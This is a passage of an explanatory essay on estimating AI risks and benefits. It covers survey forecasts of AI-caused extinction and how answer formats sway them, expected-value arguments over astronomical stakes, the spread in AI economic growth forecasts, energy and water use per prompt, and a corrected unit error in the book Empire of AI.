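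The experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction as a major concern. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Nobody knows how much these differences raised the experts' median.

### Percentages and odds

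The 912 college graduates first gave percentages, like everyone else, and their median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up survey, they read ten examples of events with known odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated each risk by filling in the X in "1 in X". Their median for AI-caused extinction fell to 1 in 30 million, and their median for extinction from any cause fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million.

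The follow-up changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so two of the four possible combinations are missing:

| Answer format | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | not tested |
| 1 in X | not tested | 1 in 30 million |

Percentages might keep people's answers between 1 and 99. If so, asking for odds instead would lower the answers even without examples. Or the examples might act as anchors, pulling later answers toward the numbers they contain. If so, people would also give tiny percentages after reading that lightning kills 0.0003 percent of people. An experiment that filled in the table could distinguish these explanations. It would also need a version with only common events as examples, such as rolling a five, to show whether rare examples have a larger effect than common ones.

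Even with a complete experiment, we wouldn't know which answer to believe. The examples may have informed people as well as anchoring them. Someone who learns the odds of death by lightning can see that a 2 percent risk is 6,000 times as large, and may decide that 2 percent was a careless answer. But reading a list of freak events may also lead people to treat an AI catastrophe as another one.

Each median was near the low end of its scale. The graduates may have believed only that extinction was "very unlikely" and chosen a number that sounded right in each format. If so, neither number measures their belief even to within several orders of magnitude.

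Percentages can't be the whole explanation, because people do give very small ones. The graduates' median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.0001 percent, or one in a million.

### Would experts change their answers too?

No one seems to have published a test of the odds format on AI experts or superforecasters. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect on them, since most experts already had views on the topic and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect could be large. If the odds format lowered the experts' median by two orders of magnitude instead of nearly six, the median would fall from 3 percent to 0.03 percent. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists finding better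 ways to elicit low probabilities as one of the institute's research goals.

The same doubt applies to surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. Depending on the wording, the median chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 or 10 percent. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which the survey's leader wrote in 2025, argues that these researchers probably didn't mean something far smaller:

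- Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 percent and feels they should enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many researchers gave answers above 10 percent, which are hard to read as clumsy attempts at a tiny number.
- Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher answers, although they had had more chances to reconsider.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the graduates did what was supposed to be unlikely. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction from any cause later fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million. The third argument is subject to selection bias, since people who find a risk alarming tend to think about it more. The second is the strongest. A researcher who answers 30 percent is expressing serious concern, whatever the format, and enough researchers gave such answers that the average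 risk can't be tiny unless they are badly wrong.

AI Impacts also checked whether worried researchers had pushed up the result by being more likely to respond. Only 15 percent of those invited took part, but the invitation didn't mention risk, and the median was still 5 percent among people who had given the subject little or no thought. Selection therefore probably doesn't explain the 5 percent, though this doesn't show that people who have thought little about the subject can estimate the risk.

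### Accuracy so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts had almost the same overall accuracy, so these results give little reason to trust one group's estimates of extinction over the other's. Both groups did much better than the public, but as individuals they did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue.

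Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Averaged over four benchmarks, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred a 9.7 percent probability, and experts had given it 24.6 percent. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent.

This favors the experts' forecasts of AI progress, but the experts may simply expect more from technology in general. They were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Machines worldwide removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tons and the experts' was 0.60 million, errors of 1.5 and 1.8 orders of magnitude.

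Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use it to choose between 0.38 and 3 percent. Among the public, more accurate people tended to give lower estimates of the risks. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on extinction forecasts comes slowly and that good short-term proxies are hard to find.

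### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant. In the other, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

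| Catastrophe by | Median, slow progress | Median, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than 12 for 2030. Forecasters in 2022 expected slower progress than occurred, so by their own reasoning their estimates may be too low. The new figures can't confirm this, because one set of estimates is for a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of people and the other is for extinction, which is much more severe.

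The panel's other answers suggest that the public distinguishes less than forecasters do between disasters of different sizes. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the public gave 35 percent. In 2022, superforecasters had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2050 at 0.03 percent, and the graduates at 1 percent. Superforecasters therefore considered the smaller disaster about 2,300 times as likely as extinction, compared with 35 times for the public. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the surveys were four years apart and used different people.

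People who work on reducing these risks give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They attended because they worried about such risks, so their median is weak evidence of what experts in general think. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that such numbers sound scientific but are not based on data.

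Shendruk is right that the figures are opinions. AI Impacts answers this kind of objection by pointing out that any policy on AI already depends on a guess about the risk, even if nobody writes it down. Writing the guess down makes it easier to challenge, though AI Impacts also warns against acting on the exact numbers.

Recent polls mostly measure concern:

- In a September 2026 poll, about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).
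- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.
- Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives stayed about the same, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

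Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 and someone who thinks it is 1 in 3 could both call themselves concerned, so these polls can't show whether the public's estimate is closer to 2 percent or to 1 in 30 million.

### Expected deaths among 8 billion people

Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time. Multiplying 8 billion people by the tournament's probabilities gives the expected deaths:

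| Whose median | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates, answering in odds | 1 in 30 million | about 270 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 30 million |
| Graduates, answering in percentages | 2% | 160 million |
| AI experts | 3% | 240 million |

About 63 million people die each year, so 240 million is nearly four years of deaths from all causes. The calculation treats extinction as if it happened now. If it happened in 2090, it might kill 10 billion people, most of whom aren't alive today. The larger population would raise the totals by about a quarter, whereas the choice of probability changes them by a factor of 900,000.

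Someone who doesn't know which probability to trust might be tempted to take the geometric mean, as with two bounds in a Fermi estimate. For 3 percent and 1 in 30 million, that is about 1 in 32,000, or 250,000 expected deaths. But if there is an even chance that each figure is the right one, the overall probability is the ordinary average:

0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.00000003 ≈ 0.015

The average of the two estimates is 1.5 percent, or 120 million expected deaths. Even someone who gives the 3 percent estimate only a one in ten chance of being right should use about 0.3 percent, or 24 million expected deaths. The low estimate barely affects the result, which depends mostly on how much weight the high one deserves.

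A small change in wording can also shift the answer by more than an order of magnitude. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why mathematicians should work on AI safety. He multiplies a 0.1 percent reduction in the probability of extinction by the world's population and gets more than eight million expected lives saved. That result requires a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 3 to 2.9 percent. Removing 0.1 percent of a 3 percent risk would save about 240,000 expected lives.

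### Treating extinction as one more disaster

People can neglect scope by responding to extinction much as they would to a smaller disaster, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). Raising a possible death toll from 10 million to 100 million doesn't make anyone ten times as determined to prevent it. He added that extinction can put people into a different way of thinking, in which they ask whether humanity deserves to survive, although they would never ask that about a child they knew.

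Suppose someone's concern about deaths has an elasticity of 0.2, which is close to what the British flood study found. Extinction would kill 1,000 times as many people as a disaster with 8 million deaths, but it would concern them only four times as much. Even if they handled probabilities perfectly, they would worry more about a 15 percent chance of the smaller disaster than about a 3 percent chance of extinction, although the expected deaths are 1.2 million for the smaller disaster and 240 million for extinction.

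*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a study based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most said extinction was the worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead, or between 80 percent dead and everyone dead. Parfit thought the second kind of difference was much greater, because extinction also prevents all future generations. Fewer than a quarter of participants in the basic version of the experiment chose the second difference as the greater one.

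The first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills another 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only people now alive should consider the first difference four times as large. Most people's answers fit that calculation, so they aren't necessarily examples of scope neglect. These people either disagree with Parfit about whether to count people who would otherwise have lived in the future, or haven't thought about those future people.

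Some people seem not to have thought about future generations. When asked to consider the long-term consequences, only about half agreed with Parfit that extinction would be uniquely bad. About three quarters agreed when survival would lead to a very good, long-lasting future. Some philosophers hold that failing to create happy people harms nobody, which would make it correct to leave future generations out of the total. People who doubt that the future will be good can also reach that conclusion.

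### Starting from 1 percent

The opposite error is to multiply an enormous stake by a probability that is too high. Many people use 1 percent to mean "very unlikely", but for an unfamiliar danger, 1 percent is no more natural an estimate than 1 in a million. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, 1 percent gives 10¹⁴ expected lives lost and 1 in a million gives 10¹⁰. Both numbers sound vast, so the error in the probability is easy to miss.

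One test is to apply the same default to every danger of the same kind. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to each of 200 independent ways that humanity could end this century is committed to an 87 percent chance that one of them will happen:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

Expert surveys may have a version of this problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance each of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if current trends continued. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85 percent. The risks surely overlap, since one cyberattack could count under several headings, so the answers can't simply be added up, and the experts may not have contradicted themselves. But asking about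 each risk separately may have encouraged them to give every one a noticeable probability.

A very small probability is also hard to justify. An estimate of 1 in 30 million requires great knowledge, because a person who made 30 million independent claims with that much confidence should expect to be wrong only about once. The chance that our own reasoning is wrong also limits how low the estimate can go, as it does for small accident risks. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of a serious mistake in the argument for safety, and a 1 in 100 chance of extinction given such a mistake, the risk is already at least 1 in 10,000. Skilled forecasters considered the Mathematical Olympiad result very unlikely only three years before it happened, which is another reason to be cautious about very low estimates.

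A default probability of 1 percent isn't justified for every threat someone might invent. AI is different because many people who build or study it have independently put the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent or more, and because it has repeatedly advanced faster than forecasters expected. Their estimates could all be wrong in the same direction, but they are evidence, unlike a number someone chose because it sounded small.

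### Astronomical stakes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts future people too. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be

10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶ lives

Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁸ expected lives, a hundred times as many as an action certain to save a million people. Bostrom also considers settling space and running minds on computers, which could allow 10⁵² lives. He argues that if this figure has even a 1 percent chance of being right, tiny reductions in risk are far more valuable than the first estimate implies.

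David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) and later work that such calculations leave out the risks of later centuries. Surviving this century is worth a billion more years only if humanity also survives the next ten million centuries. Suppose the chance of extinction in every later century is r. If humanity gets through this one, it can expect to see

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

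further centuries. If v people live in each, raising the chance of surviving this century by δ saves δ × v / r expected lives. The table uses Bostrom's billion people per century and his reduction of 10⁻⁸.

| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected further centuries | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 100 million |

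Bostrom's result therefore requires a later risk of about 1 in 10 million per century. People who think humanity is in great danger today have to explain why the danger will fall so far. Thorstad's point is a problem for them, because the more risk they expect in every century, the less surviving each century is worth.

The usual reply is that AI could itself end the danger. A civilization with safe and very capable AI might prevent wars and pandemics, and one spread over many planets would be hard to destroy. Thorstad doubts that there is strong evidence for such a large fall in risk. But defenders of Bostrom don't need to be confident about it, because if there is even a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall to 1 in 10 million per century, the reduction still saves a million expected lives. This argument uses the default of 1 percent again, this time for a claim about the next billion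 years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead. If the probability of that claim were 1 in a million, the expected number of lives saved would fall from a million to 100.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, it would be unclear whether to multiply them by values this large. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2024) shows that every answer has an unattractive consequence. In its argument, someone who is certain to live one more good year is offered a series of trades. Each trade makes the length of life ten times greater but multiplies the chance of getting it by 0.999, which looks excellent. After 14,000 trades, the person has less than a one in a million chance of living 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly die at once.

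Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts every trade. Such a theory will give up any certain benefit for a small enough chance of a large enough one. A theory that refuses at some point is timid, because it turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to say that each trade is an improvement but the last position isn't better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

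Timid theories, which put an upper limit on value, imply that scope insensitivity is correct once the numbers are large enough. On such a theory, a future with 10⁵² lives may be hardly better than one with 10¹⁶, in which case someone who responds to them almost equally isn't making a mistake. It is hard to say where the limit lies and why the last billion lives before it should matter more than the first billion after it.

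Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless side in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argues that if we reject this position, we must either treat almost identical gambles very differently or let our choices depend on facts they can't affect, such as how well people fared in distant places or the remote past. These consequences seem worse to him than accepting a long shot.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, but he accepts that other people may have different ones. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 ignores roughly that chance of dying within the next day. The two thresholds are about 11 orders of magnitude apart, which supports the objection that any cutoff is arbitrary.

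The rule also needs to specify which probability we round. Suppose AI has a 3 percent chance of causing extinction, and a $1 billion program would remove 1 percent of that risk. The program has a 1 in 3,300 chance of preventing extinction, which exceeds even Buffon's threshold. But if 100,000 people each give $10,000, each gift is responsible for only about a 3 in 1 billion chance. A donor who uses Buffon's threshold will ignore that chance, and if every donor does so, nobody will fund a program that they all agree is worthwhile. Each gift's chance is above Monton's threshold, but the chance from a small enough gift would fall below it too.

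### Conclusions that don't need astronomical stakes

Much of the case for reducing AI risk does not depend on counting future generations or on tiny probabilities. If the risk is 3 percent, the same $1 billion program would save 2.4 million expected lives among people alive today, at about $420 each. At 0.38 percent, it would save 304,000, at about $3,300 each. Both costs are below the roughly $5,000 that the most effective global health charities spend to save a life. At 1 in 30 million, the program would save fewer than three expected lives, at about $375 million each.

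US agencies are willing to spend about $13 million to prevent one death. By that standard, the program is worth its cost if the risk is higher than about 1 in a million. The assumption that the program removes 1 percent of the risk is a guess, and could easily be too high by two orders of magnitude. In that case the risk would have to exceed about 1 in 10,000, and both tournament medians are still above that.

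At these probabilities, someone can accept Thorstad's criticism, reject Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, ignore every chance below 1 in 10,000 and still support spending billions of dollars on AI safety. To conclude that reducing extinction risk is more important than all other causes combined, or that cutting it by a millionth of a percentage point is better than saving a million people, we also have to count future generations in full and expect them to be safe for a very long time. If a program has only a tiny chance of success, we also have to multiply that chance by the value of success, where Monton or Buffon might ignore it.

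Some decisions about percent-level risks also depend on whether future generations count. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by two years would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, saving 8 million expected lives among people now alive. If the delay also postponed medical advances that would prevent a tenth of the world's 63 million annual deaths, it would lead to about 12.6 million additional deaths. The delay would then do more harm than good if only people alive today count, but including just one later generation of 8 billion would raise the expected lives saved to 16 million and reverse the answer.

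## Estimating AI's economic gains and resource use

Forecasters disagree by orders of magnitude about AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Some of the disagreement is about the future, and some comes from comparing numbers in different units.

### Growth forecasts in one unit

Economists may report AI's effect as a total gain over ten years, as extra growth per year, or as an overall growth rate. We can convert all three into percentage points of extra growth per year. For example, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by at most 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

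*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts. The table converts seven of them, from Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the OECD, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, Goldman Sachs, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy. Cunningham's own table lists the last two as 18 and 30 percent extra growth, but those are total growth rates, so normal growth has to be subtracted first.

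| Forecast | Result as published | Extra growth per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | TFP up 0.71% after ten years | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | GDP up 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 |
| OECD, 2024 | TFP growth up 0.25 to 0.6 points | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | TFP growth up 0.68 points | 0.68 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Labor productivity growth up almost 1.5 points | 1.5 |
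| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Growth of 18% a year | about 16 |
| *GATE* | Growth of 30% a year by 2035 | about 27 |

The highest forecast is almost 400 times the lowest. The rows don't measure exactly the same thing, but the effect of this is small compared with that gap. Aghion and Bunel multiply a gain in TFP by about 1.5 to get the long-run gain in labor productivity. Doing the same to Acemoglu's figure would raise it only to about 0.1.

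### Breaking two estimates into factors

Acemoglu's estimate is a product of four factors. About 19.9 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost of each one, and labor makes up 57 percent of costs:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

This matches the published 0.71 percent apart from rounding. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a version of the same formula with results from experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers. In those experiments, each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8 percent. Projecting this forward gives a far larger gain:

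| Factor | Acemoglu | *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% | 1 |
| Share of those that firms automate | 23% | left out, so 100% | 4.3 |
| Gain per task | 27% | 175.1% | 6.5 |
| Labor's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1 |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.7% | 19.9% | 28 |

The two estimates agree on how many tasks AI can affect, so the gap between them comes entirely from adoption and the gain per task. Part of the difference in gain per task is a change of unit. Acemoglu's 27 percent is a saving, which can't exceed 100 percent, so the other estimate's 175.1 percent must be an increase in output per hour. Someone who produces 2.751 times as much per hour needs 36 percent of the time, a saving of 64 percent. Using 64 percent in the formula instead of 175.1 percent lowers the total gain from 19.9 to 7.2 percent.

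The factor of 28 is therefore the product of about 2.8 from the change of unit, 2.4 from larger savings and 4.3 from assuming that firms automate every exposed task. For small gains, the two units give nearly the same answer. For gains this large, the right answer depends on how much use the economy has for extra output from the affected tasks. If it has little, 7 percent is the better guess.

Acemoglu's savings figure is probably too low now, because it comes from studies of much weaker models. His adoption figure of 23 percent is harder to fault. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI use is growing rapidly but most firms still use it lightly or not at all. Penn Wharton uses the same adoption figure and gets about twice Acemoglu's result, largely because it counts 40 percent of GDP as exposed to AI.

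### Feedback into research

No choice of values for these four factors can produce decades of 30 percent growth. If AI did every task for free, the cost of today's output would fall by 57 percent, and the same spending would buy 2.3 times as much. Spread over ten years, that gain would amount to growth of about 9 percent a year, which would then stop. Explosive growth requires a fifth factor, the use of gains from AI to produce further gains.

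*GATE* models a loop in which investment in chips and research increases the computing power available for AI, which lets AI do more tasks and raises output, and people then invest part of the extra output in AI. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu could not claim to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy because he left out the most important part, its effect on research. This is a fair criticism of how widely people have applied his number, though the omission matters less for a ten-year forecast than for a fifty-year one.

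Including the loop does not guarantee an explosion. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, let AI automate research as well as production, but assume that tasks are "weak links", meaning that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A simple case shows how much this matters. Let σ measure how easily one task can replace another, and let k = (1 − σ)/σ. In their model, output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task, with weights αᵢ:

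Y⁻ᵏ = α₁Y₁⁻ᵏ + α₂Y₂⁻ᵏ + …

When σ is below 1, k is positive, so a task with infinite output adds zero to the right side. Suppose AI does this to tasks that account for a share s of costs. Those tasks contributed a share s of the sum, so Y⁻ᵏ falls to (1 − s) times its old value, and

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. At that value, output would rise by only about 19 percent if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. Output would rise by 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 238 percent at σ = 0.75.

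The calculation keeps every other input where it is, which is a severe assumption. If the workers and machines that AI replaced moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ), and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 78 percent. Jones and Tonetti's full model does let them move, and also lets AI take over more tasks each year. Its results depend mainly on a number Φ, which combines the returns to research with how strongly new ideas speed up automation. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth eventually settles at

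Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, or 1 percent a year in the model. A Φ of 0.90 gives 9 percent growth, 0.95 gives 19 percent and 0.98 gives 49 percent, so near the threshold a small error in Φ causes a huge error in the forecast.

The model's growth forecast changes greatly when one input, how much faster machines improve than people, increases by a factor of 2.6. With 3.6 percentage points a year, the average for private business, Φ is 0.95, but the economy approaches its final growth rate so slowly that growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent by 2075. With 9.5 points, the figure for the computer industry, Φ is 2.06. Growth then approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

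Other work estimates stronger feedback. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) describe one simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* in which growth becomes infinite within six years if AI takes over all software research and just 5 percent of tasks elsewhere. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that a million AI researchers working at once may not get a million times as much done as one, which such models can leave out.

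Investment also limits how fast the loop runs. According to Cunningham, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 in GATE was about $25 trillion. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US spending on data centers and the equipment in them at about $840 billion a year. That is about one-thirtieth of the GATE figure, though GATE covers the whole world. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't personally expect 30 percent growth in the next ten years.

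Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI and policy specialists, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-term projections. Economists who imagined AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 still expected growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050. Forecasts differed more because people disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy than because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

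### What the boom has added so far

The AI boom has already raised US output, but mostly through spending. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what GDP would have been without the extra data centers. He found that they raised GDP in the third quarter of 2026 by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent when he included the rise in share prices that came with the boom.

Those figures look small next to the buildout because they don't measure total spending. Total spending on data centers and their equipment is about 2.5 percent of GDP, and the part above its earlier trend is 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumes that three quarters of that part goes to imports, which don't count toward US GDP, leaving about 0.3 percent. Treating total spending as the gain in GDP would overstate the gain by a factor of eight.

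The extra spending began in mid-2024, so 0.3 percent is roughly 0.13 points of extra growth a year, twice Acemoglu's figure. But the two aren't directly comparable, because Acemoglu estimated a lasting rise in productivity, while the boost from building lasts only as long as the building does. If spending stays at the share of GDP it is due to reach by the end of 2026, the effect Furman estimates levels off at about 0.45 percent and stops adding to growth. If the boom ends and that share falls back to its earlier level, he expects growth to lose about half a point in the next year.

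Furman also thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Ma (2026) reports a more optimistic reading of the 2025 data in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Carollo and colleagues agree that productivity has picked up, but think the likely causes predate the spread of generative AI. The national totals don't yet show which explanation is right.

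### Energy and water per prompt

Estimates of AI's resource use also range widely. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used measurements of Google's own machines from May 2025 and found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water, or about five drops. The researchers work for Google, which has an interest in a low figure, but they counted idle machines, cooling and other overhead. Counting only the active chips, as some earlier studies did, would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

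Outside estimates of the energy used by one prompt range from about 0.3 to nearly 7 watt-hours. They may differ partly because they were made at different times. Google cut the energy for its median prompt 33-fold in one year, which implies about 8 watt-hours at the start. At that rate, a correct estimate could be 1.5 orders of magnitude too high a year later.

The French company Mistral reported that a typical answer uses 45 milliliters of water, 170 times Google's figure. Mistral assessed the whole life cycle of its model, while Google counted only the water that cools its data centers. Power plants also use water, and by one estimate only about 15 percent of the water that AI consumes in the United States is used at the data center. If that share held for Google, including power plants would raise its figure to about 1.7 milliliters per prompt.

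### From one prompt to a national total

To turn this into a national total, we need the number of prompts, which Google doesn't give. Suppose that each of 330 million Americans sent ten a day, or 3.3 billion in all. Multiplying as in a Fermi estimate gives

3.3 × 10⁹ × 0.24 Wh = 7.9 × 10⁸ Wh, or 790 megawatt-hours a day

3.3 × 10⁹ × 0.26 mL = 8.6 × 10⁸ mL, or 860,000 liters a day

Elsworth and colleagues estimate that one prompt uses about as much electricity as nine seconds of television. Ten prompts a day would match 90 seconds of television, and an hour of television a day would use 40 times as much. If every American sent ten prompts a day, cooling would take about 230,000 gallons of water daily. In *The AI water issue is fake*, Willison quotes the blogger Andy Masley's estimate that an average American's way of life consumes 422 gallons of fresh water a day, including the water that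 goes into food and goods. By that estimate, the whole country's prompts would use about as much water as 540 people.

A second estimate, based on different information, suggests that the first is far too low for AI as a whole. Masley estimates that American AI data centers used 10.6 million gallons of water a day in 2023, about as much as 25,000 people use. That is 46 times the first estimate, even though there was less AI then.

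One reason for the gap is that the industry's total depends on the mean prompt, while Google reported the median, which is a good guide only to what a single text question uses. A few long requests can raise the mean far above the median. If use per prompt were lognormally distributed with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the mean would be about 14 times the median, which would close most of the gap. The per-prompt figure also leaves out training, images, video and software agents that work for hours.

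Even the larger figure is less than 0.01 percent of the 132 billion gallons of fresh water the United States consumes each day. All US data centers, most of which served the ordinary internet, used 200 to 250 million gallons a day in 2023, or about 0.2 percent of that total.

### The water error in *Empire of AI*

The journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* described a data center that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a district of about 88,000 people in Santiago, Chile. The book stated that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as all the residents. Hao had divided Google's figure of 169 liters per second by the residents' use in 2019:

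5,329,584,000 liters / 5,097,946 liters = 1,045

The second number was actually in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters, so the correct ratio is 1.045. The digits are the same with or without the error, as with budgets of $718 million and $718 billion, so nothing in the division looks wrong.

Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, found the mistake by working out what the figure meant for one person:

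5,097,946 / (88,000 × 365) = 0.16 liters a day

An adult needs at least two liters a day just to drink. Read as cubic meters, the same figure gives 159 liters per person a day, close to the Chilean average of about 180. Masley also pointed out that a thousand times the water used by 88,000 people is enough for 88 million, over four times the population of Chile.

When Hao and Masley first discussed the figure online, Hao explained that it came from the local water agency's answer to a freedom of information request that specified liters. The figure had seemed strange to her, and her Chilean collaborator asked the agency whether the units were wrong, but it never replied. Other journalists and organizations that had followed the story supported the number, so she used it. Masley answered that, according to a public document, the whole water system used 54.1 million cubic meters a year, and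 that Cerrillos accounted for about a tenth of it. A tenth is about 5.4 million cubic meters, almost exactly the number Hao had read as liters.

Hao publicly acknowledged the error in November 2025 (Undark, 2025). In December, she published a full explanation, confirming that the agency's document had labeled figures in cubic meters as liters (Hao, 2025). She thanked Masley, took full responsibility and accepted that checking the numbers for plausibility would have prevented the mistake. She corrected the sentence to state that the data center could use more water than the population of Cerrillos.

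Hao had suspected the right error before the book came out, but she checked it by asking other people, who may have been relying on the same document. Dividing the figure by the number of people and days was a way to check it without relying on anyone else's answer.

She also corrected the book's statement that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. The study she cited gave that figure for water withdrawn, most of which power plants return to its source. It estimated that about one-eleventh as much would be lost to evaporation.

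### Small per prompt, large for one town

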